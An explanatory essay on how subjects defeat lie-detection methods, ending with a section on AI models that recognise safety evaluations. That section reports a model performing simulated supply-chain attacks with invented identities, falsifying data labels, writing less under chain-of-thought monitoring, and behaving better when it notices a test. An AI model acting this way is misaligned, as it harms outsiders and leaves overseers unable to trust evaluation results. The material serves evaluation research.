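Charles Honts and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1996 experiment, according to Elaad and Zvi. When guilty people manipulated their responses to two neutral items, they became harder to detect from skin responses but not from breathing, and physical countermeasures generally worked better than mental ones. In *Influence of countermeasures on the validity of the Concealed Information Test*, Peth, Suchotzki and Gamer (2016) assigned 60 guilty participants to use physical, mental or no countermeasures, and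 compared them with 20 innocent participants. Countermeasures affected skin conductance more than heart rate or breathing, and physical ones again had the larger effect. A score combining the three measures still separated guilty from innocent people, and held up fairly well against mental countermeasures.

That helps examiners, because they can't see mental countermeasures. But examiners who have to rely on breathing instead of skin conductance start from an average AUC of 0.78 rather than 0.86. It is also unclear why breathing resists countermeasures. The ones in these experiments raise arousal, which makes people sweat, whereas recognition suppresses breathing. People can deliberately change their breathing much more easily than their sweating. The breathing measure may therefore have stayed accurate because the participants weren't trying to change their breathing, and an examinee who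 knew how examiners score it might do better.

Elaad and Zvi objected that earlier experimenters had told people exactly which items to manipulate. They let 120 guilty participants use a verbal countermeasure on the neutral items as often as they liked, and compared them with 41 who couldn't. The AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.78 for skin conductance and from 0.81 to 0.74 for the pulse in a finger, and rose from 0.68 to 0.72 for breathing. None of these changes was statistically significant, although average skin and pulse responses to the true items were significantly lower. Any examiner would notice this countermeasure, so we can't infer much about covert ones from its small effect.

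### Advice, explanation and feedback

An eye-movement experiment comes closest to separating the kinds of knowledge a subject can have. Delmas, Ciocan and colleagues (2023), in *Resistance of a short-term memory concealed information test with famous faces*, showed people four faces for five seconds and asked them to memorise all four. In half the trials, one face was famous. People looked at the famous face first, then avoided it after about a second, presumably because they needed time to memorise the strangers.

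The experimenters asked several groups of 15 to hide their familiarity with the famous faces. One group got only the advice to look equally at all four faces, and their gaze still followed the usual pattern. A second group also saw a graph of the pattern and an explanation of it, which weakened the pattern without removing it. A third group saw the same explanation and, halfway through, a graph of their own eye movements, and the pattern disappeared in their remaining trials.

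So even a response that people can control voluntarily may be hard to correct without feedback. But when Delmas and colleagues trained a classifier on several features of the eye movements, including how often and how long people looked at each face, it could still distinguish famous faces from unknown ones in the feedback group. The AUC was 1.0 when the classifier was trained on data from other members of the group.

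That result is less reassuring for two reasons. The classifier was trained on data from people who were using the same countermeasure and had been taught it in the same way, and an examiner would rarely have such data. Also, when the experimenters randomly labelled faces as famous or unknown, the AUC in this group was still 0.82 instead of about 0.5, so some of the classifier's success may have had nothing to do with recognition. A separate analysis, in which the classifier was trained on earlier trials with the same person, gave an AUC of 0.99 and did not have this problem.

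### The contest over the P300

Researchers measure the P300 with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A single recording is too noisy to use, so they present each item many times and average the results. The wave is largest for items that are rare, recognised and meaningful. It follows within a second of the item appearing, so many researchers hoped that examinees would be unable to interfere with it.

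In the original version of the test, words or pictures appear one at a time. Most are neutral, a few show the true item, and a few are *targets*, which every examinee knows and must acknowledge with a different button. The targets force examinees to pay attention and show the examiner that the equipment is working. In someone with guilty knowledge, the true item should produce a large P300, much as the targets do.

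Rosenfeld's group showed in 2004 that people could beat this version. A test about a mock crime detected 82% of eleven guilty participants, but only 18% when they retook it a week later using countermeasures. The countermeasures made some neutral items meaningful, so these produced large P300s too. In 2008 Mertens and Allen reported similar failures in another laboratory, with three variants of the countermeasures.

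Murphy and Rissman explain that the targets were partly responsible for the test's weakness. Examinees who are watching for a target have less attention to spare for the true item, so its P300 is smaller than it could be. The gap between the true item and the neutral ones is therefore modest, which makes it easier to close with a countermeasure.

Rosenfeld's group responded in 2008 with the *complex trial protocol*, which splits each trial in two. The examinee first sees either the true item or a neutral one, and presses the same button for both to confirm having seen it. About a second later, a target or a non-target appears, and the examinee has to choose between responses only at that point. The true item produces a larger P300 when the examinee doesn't have to make a decision at the same time.

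*Decoding deception with the P300* (Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner, 2025) collects results from experiments with both versions. These include the experiments by Rosenfeld's group and by Mertens and Allen, as well as tests of the complex trial protocol by Rosenfeld and Labkovsky (2010), Winograd and Rosenfeld (2011), Hu and colleagues (2012), and Lukács and colleagues (2016). The table shows the share of guilty participants each test detected.

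| Experiment | Version | Without countermeasures | With countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2004 | Original | 82% | 18% |
| Mertens and Allen, 2008 | Original | 47% | 11–27% |
| Rosenfeld and Labkovsky, 2010 | Complex trial | 100% | 100% |
| Winograd and Rosenfeld, 2011 | Complex trial | 83% | 100% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2012 | Complex trial | 100% | 71–92% |
| Lukács and colleagues, 2016 | Complex trial | 93% | 80–88% |

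Each group had only 11 to 16 people, so a single person changes these figures by 6 to 9 percentage points, and small differences mean little. The difference between the two versions is too large to dismiss for this reason. The protocol isn't immune to countermeasures, though. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, detection fell from 100% to 92% when participants used them on two neutral items, to 83% with four and to 71% with six. Lukács and colleagues described their study as the first independent test of the protocol. It supports the claim that the protocol resists countermeasures, but it also found some loss of detection.

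Countermeasures also tend to slow people's button presses, which could alert an examiner. But Murphy and Rissman report that people can learn to avoid the delay. P300 tests still detected more than 80% of people who had learned to do this, compared with over 90% in ordinary tests.

### The omit effect

Using a countermeasure on every neutral item works against the examinee in the complex trial protocol, because it increases the P300 to the true item. Meixner and Rosenfeld (2010), in *Countermeasure Mechanisms in a P300-Based Concealed Information Test*, suspected that the true item stood out as the only one for which the examinee did nothing.

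They tested this *omit effect* with three groups. The first group had guilty knowledge and made an extra response to every neutral item but not to the true one. The second group was innocent, saw only neutral items, and left out the response to one of them. The third group had guilty knowledge and responded to every item. The first group showed the largest P300 to the critical item, so recognition and omission together produced a larger wave than either did alone.

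The effect resembles the trap in Lykken's scoring, but here the examinee's own brain response produces it. Leaving several neutral items alone gives the examiner an undistorted baseline, while leaving none alone draws attention to the true item. The results of Hu and colleagues indicate that countermeasures can still work to some extent between these extremes.

Subjects can also try to suppress the memory itself. Murphy and Rissman cite two papers, from 2013 and 2015, which reported that people could voluntarily reduce the P300 to details of an event they had experienced. This contradicts the assumption that people can't control their response to the true item. Changing the task may prevent this suppression, and people may be unable to suppress their response to long-established knowledge such as their own name. Murphy and Rissman think countermeasures have a modest effect on a well-designed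 complex trial test and that only highly trained people may be able to use them.

### What the 2025 meta-analysis found

Knappe and colleagues combined 54 results, some of them from different conditions of the same experiment. The average *d* was 1.59 (95% confidence interval 1.38 to 1.80), lower than the 1.89 Meijer and colleagues had found. Results varied so much that the *d* in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.31 to 2.87.

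Knappe and colleagues entered the protocol, the countermeasures and the type of true item into one regression. Countermeasures lowered *d* by 1.05 under the original version, and the complex trial protocol added 1.11 back. The simple averages differed less, at 1.35 with countermeasures and 1.67 without, and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.29). But two-thirds of the results with countermeasures came from the complex trial protocol, so their average mostly reflected the version designed to resist them.

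For mock crimes, the regression implies the following values:

| Version | *d* without countermeasures | *d* with countermeasures | AUC without | AUC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.30 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Complex trial | 1.24 | 1.30 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The protocol's apparently complete protection is uncertain. The confidence interval for the 1.11 runs from 0.03 to 2.19, so the protocol may prevent almost none of the loss or more than all of it. Only five results with countermeasures used the original version, and three came from Mertens and Allen. Knappe and colleagues also classified the first week of Rosenfeld's 2004 experiment as a complex trial test, although that protocol did not exist until four years later. Correcting this would probably strengthen their conclusion, because it would add a high score to the results for the original version without countermeasures.

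A more important limit for anyone worried about determined opponents is that they left out studies in which participants practiced or received feedback on their performance. Their result applies to people who have been told how to use a countermeasure, but it may not hold for people who have spent weeks rehearsing in front of an EEG display.

### A test that reports back to the examinee

In *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain‐based feedback concealed information test*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2022) also measured a second response. After each item, the examinee sees a number that supposedly shows whether the machine has detected a lie. A guilty person should care more about this number when it follows the true item, so the number itself should produce a larger P300.

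The experimenters divided 90 people into three groups of 30: innocent people, people who stole a ring in a mock crime, and people who stole the ring and used a mental countermeasure on two of the four neutral items. Each of six items appeared 60 times. The AUC for the ordinary P300, the response to the items, was 0.82 without countermeasures and 0.69 with them. The AUC for the response to the verdict was 0.80 without countermeasures and 0.86 with them. Combining all the measures worked best against people who didn't use countermeasures, but against people who did, the combination had an AUC of 0.79, lower than that of the verdict response alone.

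Chance could easily explain the rise from 0.80 to 0.86 in groups of this size, and the statistical evidence that countermeasures had no effect on the verdict response is weak. A larger problem is that the machine displayed "truth" or "lie" at random after the true item and the neutral items. Zheng and colleagues gave accurate verdicts only for the targets, to convince participants that the rest were real, and they acknowledge that this may be very important for the test's accuracy.

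The participants therefore had a countermeasure against the old part of the test but were misled about the new part. Someone who had read the paper would know that the verdicts meant nothing and would have less reason to care about them. Basing the verdicts on actual brain responses might avoid this weakness, but it would also let the examinee learn which countermeasures worked.

### Brain scans and trained classifiers

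EEG mainly detects activity near the surface of the brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain, dividing it into cubes two or three millimetres across and estimating the activity in each from changes in blood oxygen. Researchers can train a classifier on the pattern of activity across thousands of cubes instead of measuring a single wave. In principle, an examinee would find it harder to disguise so much information.

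Jesse Rissman and colleagues first applied such a classifier to memory in 2010. Participants studied 200 faces for four seconds each. About an hour later, in the scanner, they saw these faces mixed with 200 new ones and said which they recognised. The classifier learned from trials they had answered correctly, and distinguished old faces from new ones with an average accuracy of 83%, or 95% for its most confident decisions. It also worked when the researchers trained it on some people and tested it on others, and it could classify a face from a single viewing, whereas EEG needs many.

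On trials where participants had made mistakes, the classifier could hardly tell whether they had really seen the face. It detected the feeling of recognition much better than actual past exposure. This is less of a drawback for a test of concealed knowledge than for a test of eyewitnesses, since a guilty person who remembers the crime will usually have the feeling too. But it suggests a way the test could fail, because an examinee who can change the mental state that accompanies a face may change what the classifier detects.

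In a 2015 follow-up, Uncapher and colleagues asked participants to use a simple mental strategy to make studied faces seem new and new faces seem familiar. Murphy and Rissman report that the classifier's average accuracy fell to chance. The participants needed no feedback or knowledge of the classifier's mathematics. The additional information in a whole-brain scan didn't help, because the strategy changed the mental activity that produced the pattern.

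This test measured face recognition and was not a full concealed information test, which places one true item among several neutral ones. Ganis and colleagues (2011) used the full format with fMRI. According to Ben-Shakhar, detection was 100% without countermeasures and 33% with them. The loss is about as large as the one Rosenfeld's group found with the original P300 test. No redesigned scanning test has a record comparable to the complex trial protocol's.

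Scanning had little advantage over other methods to begin with. Ben-Shakhar reports that the few studies that had used fMRI to classify individuals by 2012 averaged about 86% for sensitivity and 92% for specificity. He considers these roughly equal to the results from brain waves or from several body measures combined, both of which are much easier to obtain.

Memories of real events might be harder to disguise than memories of faces studied in a laboratory, because they include more detail and context. In a 2016 experiment, Rissman and colleagues had people wear cameras for three weeks and later showed them photographs from their own lives and from other people's. A classifier distinguished participants' own events from other people's with an average accuracy of 91%. But these participants were reporting their memories honestly. A scanner and classifier may be unable to detect a simple mental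 countermeasure on a single trial, which Murphy and Rissman still count among the method's main limitations.

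## Interviews and statement analysis

Physiological tests measure responses that people find hard to control, but an interview depends on what people choose to say. A suspect who learns how an interviewer judges statements can change their own statement straight away, without needing a polygraph or an EEG to practise on. Some interview methods fail once suspects understand them. Others still work if a particular fact about the case stays secret, and one may work better if the interviewer explains it first.

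### Judging a statement by its richness

*Criteria-Based Content Analysis* (CBCA) is a checklist for deciding whether a statement describes a real experience. Psychologists developed it for children's testimony, especially in trials for sexual offences, and some recommend it for adults too. A trained rater searches a transcript for up to 19 features, including plenty of detail, quoted conversation, unusual details and descriptions of feelings. Every feature on the list, if present, counts as evidence that the experience was real.

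Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues, in *Let Me Inform You How to Tell a Convincing Story*, trace the method to Udo Undeutsch's 1967 hypothesis that a statement based on memory differs in content and quality from one based on invention. Liars supposedly find some features, such as unusual details, difficult to make up. They supposedly avoid others, though these are easy to produce, because they think they look suspicious. For example, an honest witness may say "I can't remember" or correct a mistake, while a liar worries that this will sound evasive.

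The second reason depends on liars misunderstanding the test, so it should no longer hold once someone explains the checklist to them. The first might still hold, if inventing good details is hard even for someone who knows that raters look for them.

Aldert Vrij, a psychologist at the University of Portsmouth, and two colleagues tested this in *The effect of informing liars about Criteria-Based Content Analysis* (Vrij, Kneller and Mann, 2000). They divided 45 people into three groups. One group watched a video and described it truthfully. The other two were given only an outline of the video and pretended to have seen it. One of these two groups was also told about Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA). The informed liars' CBCA scores were about as high as the truth tellers' and significantly higher than the uninformed liars'. A British CBCA expert judged most of the informed liars' statements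 to be truthful.

*Will the truth come out?* (Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues, 2002) reports the same result from a larger experiment on children and students. Truth tellers had higher CBCA scores than liars only if the liars had not learned about CBCA.

In the *Convincing Story* experiment, Vrij and colleagues repeated the procedure with 180 participants, the youngest of them six years old. While 86 of them played Connect 4 with an experimenter, someone came in and wiped formulas off a blackboard. The other 94 had to pretend that this had happened to them. All participants could earn up to £5 or a present by convincing an interviewer. About half received "light coaching", which was just advice to give a lot of detail. The rest received "heavy coaching", which included advice to quote what people had said, mention something unexpected, admit to forgetting small things and correct themselves.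 These participants then rehearsed the story with an experimenter, who prompted them when they left something out. The heavily coached group had both knowledge of the method and practice with feedback.

Other raters scored the same transcripts using Reality Monitoring, a simpler method based on research into how people tell memories from imagination. It treats sights, sounds, places and times as signs of a real memory, and reasoning ("it was cold, so I must have worn a coat") as a sign of invention.

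| Scoring method | Coaching | Average, truth tellers | Average, liars | Effect size *d* | Corresponding AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBCA (0–15) | Light | 6.50 | 5.80 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| CBCA (0–15) | Heavy | about 7.0 | about 6.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Reality Monitoring (0–5) | Light | 3.95 | 2.65 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| Reality Monitoring (0–5) | Heavy | 3.60 | 2.95 | 0.7 | 0.69 |

The effect sizes and AUCs were calculated from the averages and test statistics that Vrij and colleagues report, and the two CBCA averages for heavy coaching from their overall averages. Even with light coaching, CBCA did not distinguish well between liars and truth tellers. With heavy coaching, the difference between their scores was no longer statistically significant, although the experiment could not show that coaching had caused the decline.

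The table also overstates how well CBCA would work in practice, because the truth tellers were coached too. In a real case, a guilty person might look up the criteria while an honest witness just describes what happened. The heavily coached liars scored about 6.6, slightly more than the 6.50 of the lightly coached truth tellers, so a rater comparing those two groups would do no better than chance. The exception was the children aged six to eight, whose scores did not improve with coaching. Their training covered fewer criteria and took less than ten minutes, and Vrij and colleagues thought a longer session might have helped them.

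Reality Monitoring lost about half its effect size but still distinguished the groups. But nobody had explained the method to the participants. A liar who knew about it could leave out the reasoning and add a few sights and sounds, which seems no harder than following the CBCA advice. Its better result shows the value of using a scoring method the subject hasn't learned, but doesn't show how well Reality Monitoring would work against someone who had learned it.

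Knowing how the method works helps liars more against Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) than against the polygraph. Rovner's booklet on the polygraph did not help his guilty examinees, probably because they couldn't produce the right bodily response at the right moment. But anyone can add a quoted remark to a story, and CBCA counts such remarks as a sign of truthfulness.

### Counting the details that someone could check

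The *verifiability approach* also looks for detail, but counts only details an investigator could check. A detail qualifies if it describes an activity that involved an identifiable person, that such a person witnessed, or that something like a bank card or security camera recorded. "I dropped my last cigarette in the wet grass" is vivid but impossible to check. "The woman at the sandwich counter told me it would take five minutes" counts, because an investigator who knows the time and place could find her.

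In theory, liars prefer details that nobody can check, because these sound convincing without the risk of exposure. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) first tested this idea in *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details*, asking 38 people to write an account of a recent half hour. Liars included fewer checkable details than truth tellers and about as many uncheckable ones.

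*The verifiability approach* (2014), by the same researchers, tested informed suspects. They collected statements from 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 who hadn't, after telling half of them that someone would check whether their details were verifiable. The warning led truth tellers to provide more checkable details but had no such effect on liars, which made the two easier to tell apart.

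To see why, suppose someone has stolen an exam paper from a university office. An innocent student might write only that she had coffee in the canteen. *Fading Lies*, a study of the approach after a delay, points out that people seldom report everything they know without a prompt. After the warning, she adds that she paid by card and talked to a friend called Anna. The thief was not in the canteen, so he has no receipt or witness to add. He can invent a conversation with Anna, but the investigator might ask her about it.

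The difference from CBCA can be written as a simple condition. Suppose an explanation raises truth tellers' average score by *t* and liars' by *l*, and that scores within each group vary by a standard deviation *σ*. If *σ* stays the same, the effect size changes by

(*t* − *l*)/*σ*.

Disclosure improves the method if it raises truth tellers' scores more than liars' scores, and damages it if it raises liars' scores more. In the *Convincing Story* experiment, heavy coaching raised the CBCA scores of truth tellers by about 0.5 and those of liars by about 0.8. With the verifiability approach, disclosure should help truth tellers more, because they have checkable facts to add and liars have few or none.

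In *Applying the Verifiability Approach to insurance claims settings* (2017), 40 people described real losses and 40 described invented ones. Accuracy was near chance when claimants knew nothing about the method and about 80% when they had been warned. *Can I borrow your alibi?* tested pairs of people who claimed to have been together. In the lying pairs, one person had actually been away committing a mock crime. The approach classified 88% of pairs correctly, but all the pairs knew about the method, so this result doesn't show that the warning helped.

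### The independent replication

Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021), in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, noted that each of the 13 published reports in a recent review had at least one of the approach's three inventors as an author. In Amsterdam, they repeated the informed half of the 2014 experiment with 38 truth tellers and 34 liars. The liars stole and copied a statistics exam, while the truth tellers went about their normal business on campus. All participants were then told that the interviewer would check whether their details could be verified, and had ten minutes to prepare a written statement.

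| Experiment | Checkable details, truth tellers | Checkable details, liars | *d* for checkable details | *d* for all details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, informed group | 17.9 | 7.0 | 1.14 | 1.56 |
| Replication | 7.2 | 3.8 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The replication confirmed that truth tellers give more checkable details, but the effect was less than half as large as in the original study. Its effect of 0.50 corresponds to an AUC of 0.64, the same as for CBCA when subjects are lightly coached. Verschuere and colleagues gave the truth tellers only 15 minutes on campus instead of 30, which may have left them with less to report. Effects also typically halve when independent researchers repeat a successful psychology experiment.

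In both experiments, counting all details worked better than counting only the checkable ones, so Verschuere and colleagues questioned whether sorting them is worthwhile. It may not be when suspects don't know the method. But their participants knew that the interviewer cared about checkable details and did not know that someone would also count the rest. If interviewers announced that they were counting everything, liars could pad their statements with uncheckable details. Counting all details may well lose its advantage once suspects know about it, and neither experiment tested that.

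The replication also had no uninformed group, so it can't settle whether the warning itself helps. Evidence from several experiments gives mild support to the idea that it does. Palena and colleagues (2021), in a meta-analysis also called *The verifiability approach*, combined 20 results from 1,532 participants. The average effect for checkable details was 0.42, and it depended on whether interviewees were warned, consistent with the original experiment. However, experiments with and without a warning may also differ in other ways, such as the kind of lie.

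Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer (2021), in *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach*, found an average effect of 0.49 across 28 results. If scores follow bell curves, a threshold with equal error rates would classify about 60% of statements correctly. The effect was larger when the statement was a suspect's alibi, which is encouraging for police work. But it was smaller when participants had an incentive to appear credible, which is a concern because few laboratory incentives are as strong as the wish to avoid prison.

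### Keeping the evidence secret

In the *Strategic Use of Evidence* technique, the interviewer holds back what the police already know until the suspect has given an account. Suppose an electronic lock shows that a suspect's card opened an office at 3 p.m., shortly before a laptop disappeared. If the interviewer begins with this fact, a guilty suspect can invent an innocent reason for the visit. The interviewer instead asks for a free account of the afternoon, then asks whether the suspect went near the office, and mentions the lock only afterwards. By then a guilty suspect will often have denied being there, while an innocent one, who has less reason to hide the visit, will probably have mentioned it.

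Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested the technique with police trainees, who interviewed suspects in a mock theft. Trainees who had learned it judged 85.4% of suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for the others.

The obvious countermeasure to the strategic use of evidence is to be more open. In *Countermeasures Against the Strategic Use of Evidence Technique* (2015), Luke, Hartwig and colleagues told some of their mock suspects which tactics the interviewer was likely to use. Informed guilty suspects planned differently for the interview and chose more forthcoming strategies than uninformed ones, but the change was fairly small, and they remained less forthcoming than innocent suspects. The technique did not fail completely, though we can't easily infer from a change in strategy how many more guilty people would have escaped detection.

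A likely reason is that the suspect has learned how the technique works but not what evidence the interviewer has. A thief who understands the technique knows that the interviewer may be holding something back, which makes him more suspicious of an open question, but he still has to decide whether to admit entering the office. If he denies it and there is a record, he contradicts the evidence, and if he admits it and there is no record, he gives the police a fact they didn't have.

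The interviewer therefore has to keep the evidence in the particular case secret. As with a concealed information test, a leak from the investigation does more harm than a published description of the method. CBCA's criteria, by contrast, are the same in every case, so one explanation of them can prepare a liar for any case.

### Questions that nobody rehearsed

Liars often prepare answers to the questions they expect. In *Outsmarting the Liars* (2009), Vrij, Leal and colleagues tried to get around this by separately interviewing pairs of people who said they had eaten lunch together at a restaurant. Some pairs had, and others were lying. After the usual opening questions, the interviewer asked where things had been and in what order events had happened, and asked each person to draw the restaurant's layout. Liars who had agreed only on what they ate would have to guess the layout, so their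 drawings should match less closely than those of pairs who had been there.

The results supported Vrij and colleagues' prediction that liars' answers would match less well than truth tellers' answers, but only for unanticipated questions. Up to 80% of the liars and truth tellers could be classified correctly by how well their answers to these questions matched, and drawings were particularly useful.

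The method relies on surprise, so it is weaker when suspects expect the question. A pair who had read the paper could agree on a floor plan, or choose a restaurant they both knew and describe a real earlier visit. Interviewers can respond by changing the question. As with hidden evidence, suspects may know the general strategy and still be unable to prepare for everything. How much this protects the method depends on how many good questions interviewers use. If most ask for a drawing because that worked in 2009, suspects may need to prepare only for that.

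Unexpected questions also don't always distinguish liars from truth tellers. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, liars planned to install a virus on a network computer and used a cover story, while truth tellers planned to install presentation software. An interviewer questioned both groups before they could carry out their plans. The unanticipated questions produced longer answers, but neither human raters nor automated scoring found liars' answers less detailed or less plausible. The experiment assessed each answer on its own, without the comparison between two people that made the restaurant drawings informative. A person describing a plan can also improvise more freely than someone describing a room that exists.

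### Disclosure as part of the technique

In the *Asymmetric Information Management* technique, the interviewer begins by telling suspects, among other things, that more detailed statements are easier to judge correctly as true or false. An honest suspect wants a correct judgement and should therefore say more, while a liar wants to avoid one and should say less. Porter, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Lie-detection by strategy manipulation*, designed the instruction because earlier methods were meant to make truth tellers more forthcoming, but none were meant to make liars hold back. In terms of the condition above, the goal is a positive *t* and a negative *l*.

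Inverse's *Liar, liar*, written by the technique's developers, reports that the instruction raised the share of correct classifications from 48%, about chance, to 81% in an experiment with 104 people. These figures come from a single study by the developers themselves, and the verifiability approach also looked much stronger when its inventors tested it than it did in Amsterdam.

The instruction tells suspects that detail makes a statement easier to judge, but not that the interviewer will treat a lack of detail as a sign of lying. A liar who knew this might give a long statement full of details that nobody can check, much as the coached liars in Vrij's experiments did. The technique therefore depends on suspects not knowing how the interviewer will judge their statements, and it could fail against someone who did.

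The warning in the verifiability experiments revealed more, because it named the feature that raters would count. Naming it was safe because the thief lacks true, checkable facts, and an explanation doesn't supply any. This is the only method here for which experiments suggest that telling subjects accurately how they will be scored helps the interviewer.

### Lies in the laboratory and in real cases

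Even for the verifiability approach, the advantage depends on liars believing that someone will check what they say. In the Amsterdam replication, only 46% of participants thought this likely. Doubt was reasonable, since students running an experiment could hardly obtain camera footage or trace a stranger from the canteen. The raters counted checkable details but did not check them, so a liar who guessed this could invent a receipt and have it counted.

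Among participants who expected a check, the effect size rose from 0.50 to 0.64, as the theory predicts, but the smaller group was too small to rule out an effect of zero. A detective can make the threat of a check more credible by following up some of the details, which would also catch invented details that counting alone would miss. The method might therefore work better in real investigations than in experiments, if the police have time to check.

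The approach also failed to distinguish liars from truth tellers when Jupe, Vrij and colleagues asked people to lie or tell the truth about their occupation. Verschuere and colleagues list effect sizes in other studies from −0.03, for invented claims of post-traumatic stress disorder, to 1.22, in an insurance experiment. Someone who lies about a job or a symptom doesn't necessarily have to account for a specific period of time, and an honest person may have few witnesses or records to offer.

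It is hard to tell from published papers why one study succeeds and another fails. Neequaye (2025) complains that researchers in this field do not make their coding protocols and raw data public, so they can explain away a null result by citing information nobody else can inspect. The Amsterdam team did publish its data and coding scheme. Small differences in coding can matter because raters have to decide what counts as one detail. Even the two trained CBCA raters in the *Convincing Story* experiment gave total scores that correlated at only 0.66.

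Liars in laboratory studies are also unusually badly prepared. In the Amsterdam study, they learned that they needed an alibi only after they had stolen the exam, and had ten minutes to invent one. A thief who expects questions can buy a coffee by card on the way, talk to someone who will remember him, and later describe both truthfully. This gives him checkable details to offer, so a warning that the interviewer values them would help him too.

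## Behavioural tests that AI models recognise as tests

Evaluators can stage an event for a language model and watch what it does, whereas an interviewer can only ask a suspect about past events.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models in this way. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how AISI gave difficult cybersecurity exercises to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The exercises made it look as if internet access had been left on by accident, and AISI tested whether the model would use it to attack outsiders. In some runs it did, for example by inventing identities and offering malicious code to the developers of a public software project. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet,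 and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it.

The attacks harmed nobody because other language models simulated the whole environment. AISI used Petri, a program in which an *auditor* model invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools, a *target* model responds, and a *judge* model scores the transcript.

To defeat such a test, a model only has to notice it and behave well.

### Asking the model, reading its reasoning and probing its activations

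The simplest way to find out whether a model can recognise a test is to ask it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of people. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. Asking also prompts the model to consider whether it is seeing a test, which it may never do while it is working.

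Evaluators can instead search the model's chain of thought for remarks such as "this could be a test", usually with the help of another model. OpenAI has a wider category, *metagaming*, which covers any reasoning about feedback or oversight that goes beyond the task's scenario. If the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that makes the test result misleading, OpenAI calls the behaviour *oversight gaming*. OpenAI concedes that a monitor can only interpret the chain of thought, and can't prove that the reasoning caused the behaviour.

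Counting such remarks misses cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. In one of OpenAI's experiments, telling GPT-6 Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write disproportionately little. The newsletter Transformer argued that Astra may recognise tests more often than its remarks show, because it puts less into words than its predecessors.

Counting remarks about tests can also overstate how well models recognise tests, since models speculate about graders during real work too. OpenAI simulated programming tasks from its staff's use of the model and found almost the same rate of metagaming in the simulation as in real use. Such remarks therefore show that a model can tell tests from real use only if it makes them more often in tests.

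Researchers can use probes to look for recognition that a model never puts into words. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The probes separated test prompts from real ones and correctly classified existing safety tests, so the activations contained information about the difference. But a probe may pick up a feature of wording or format that does not affect what the model does.

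Anthropic has tried to check for that influence. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the company looked for unspoken recognition in the model's activations, then used steering to suppress it and studied the effect.

### How often models mention tests

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, first noticed a model spontaneously mentioning that it was being tested in early 2025, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, also reports that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during a large training run of an experimental model. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Anthropic's evaluators later that year found such remarks in about 13% of transcripts from Claude Sonnet 4.5, especially when the scenario was strange.

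Rates in 2026 are much higher, at least for OpenAI's models. When Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra at a very high reasoning setting, the model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 41.1% of samples, rising to 50.6% at its maximum setting. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the same very high setting. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relates that in November OpenAI reported more signs of recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz concludes that future versions will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course, but a comparison of two models is not enough to support that.

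The trend at Anthropic is less clear. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the company's findings, reports that such remarks increased by about 30% from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and the way the model phrased them, and less to a change in how it reasons about tests.

Different evaluators use different scenarios, so these figures can't show how fast recognition is rising. Recognition did increase in both like-for-like comparisons, one within a single training run and the other between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The increase doesn't seem to come from one company's careless choice of training examples. Hobbhahn reports that his team removed every example with test-aware reasoning from a small training run, but such reasoning still became more common.

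### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model could recognise every test and still behave exactly as it would in real use. Schoen and colleagues (2025) examined whether recognising a test changes behaviour, in a study by Apollo and OpenAI on training models not to scheme. According to Hobbhahn, covert behaviour, such as withholding important information from the user, became more common when they removed mentions of a test from the model's reasoning. It became less common when they inserted such remarks from another transcript into reasoning that had none.

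Because the scenario stayed the same, this experiment is better evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour than a correlation between remarks about tests and good behaviour would be. Hobbhahn calls the change statistically clear but incomplete. He suggests that many other considerations may also affect the model's behaviour, or that deleting the visible remarks may leave some recognition in the activations. If some recognition does remain, the experiment understates the effect. It could also overstate the effect, because a passage about tests may remind a model of the rules as well as of the evaluator.

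The size of the effect matters for Apollo's results on GPT-6 Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra may be more honest, or it may have recognised the test more often. Suppose that it recognised the test in a share *a* of the runs and never falsified labels in those. Its rate in the other runs would then be

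0.17% / (1 − *a*).

| Share of runs in which Astra recognised the test | Implied rate of falsified labels in the other runs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.34% |
| 90% | 1.7% |
| 99% | 17% |
| 99.5% | 34% |

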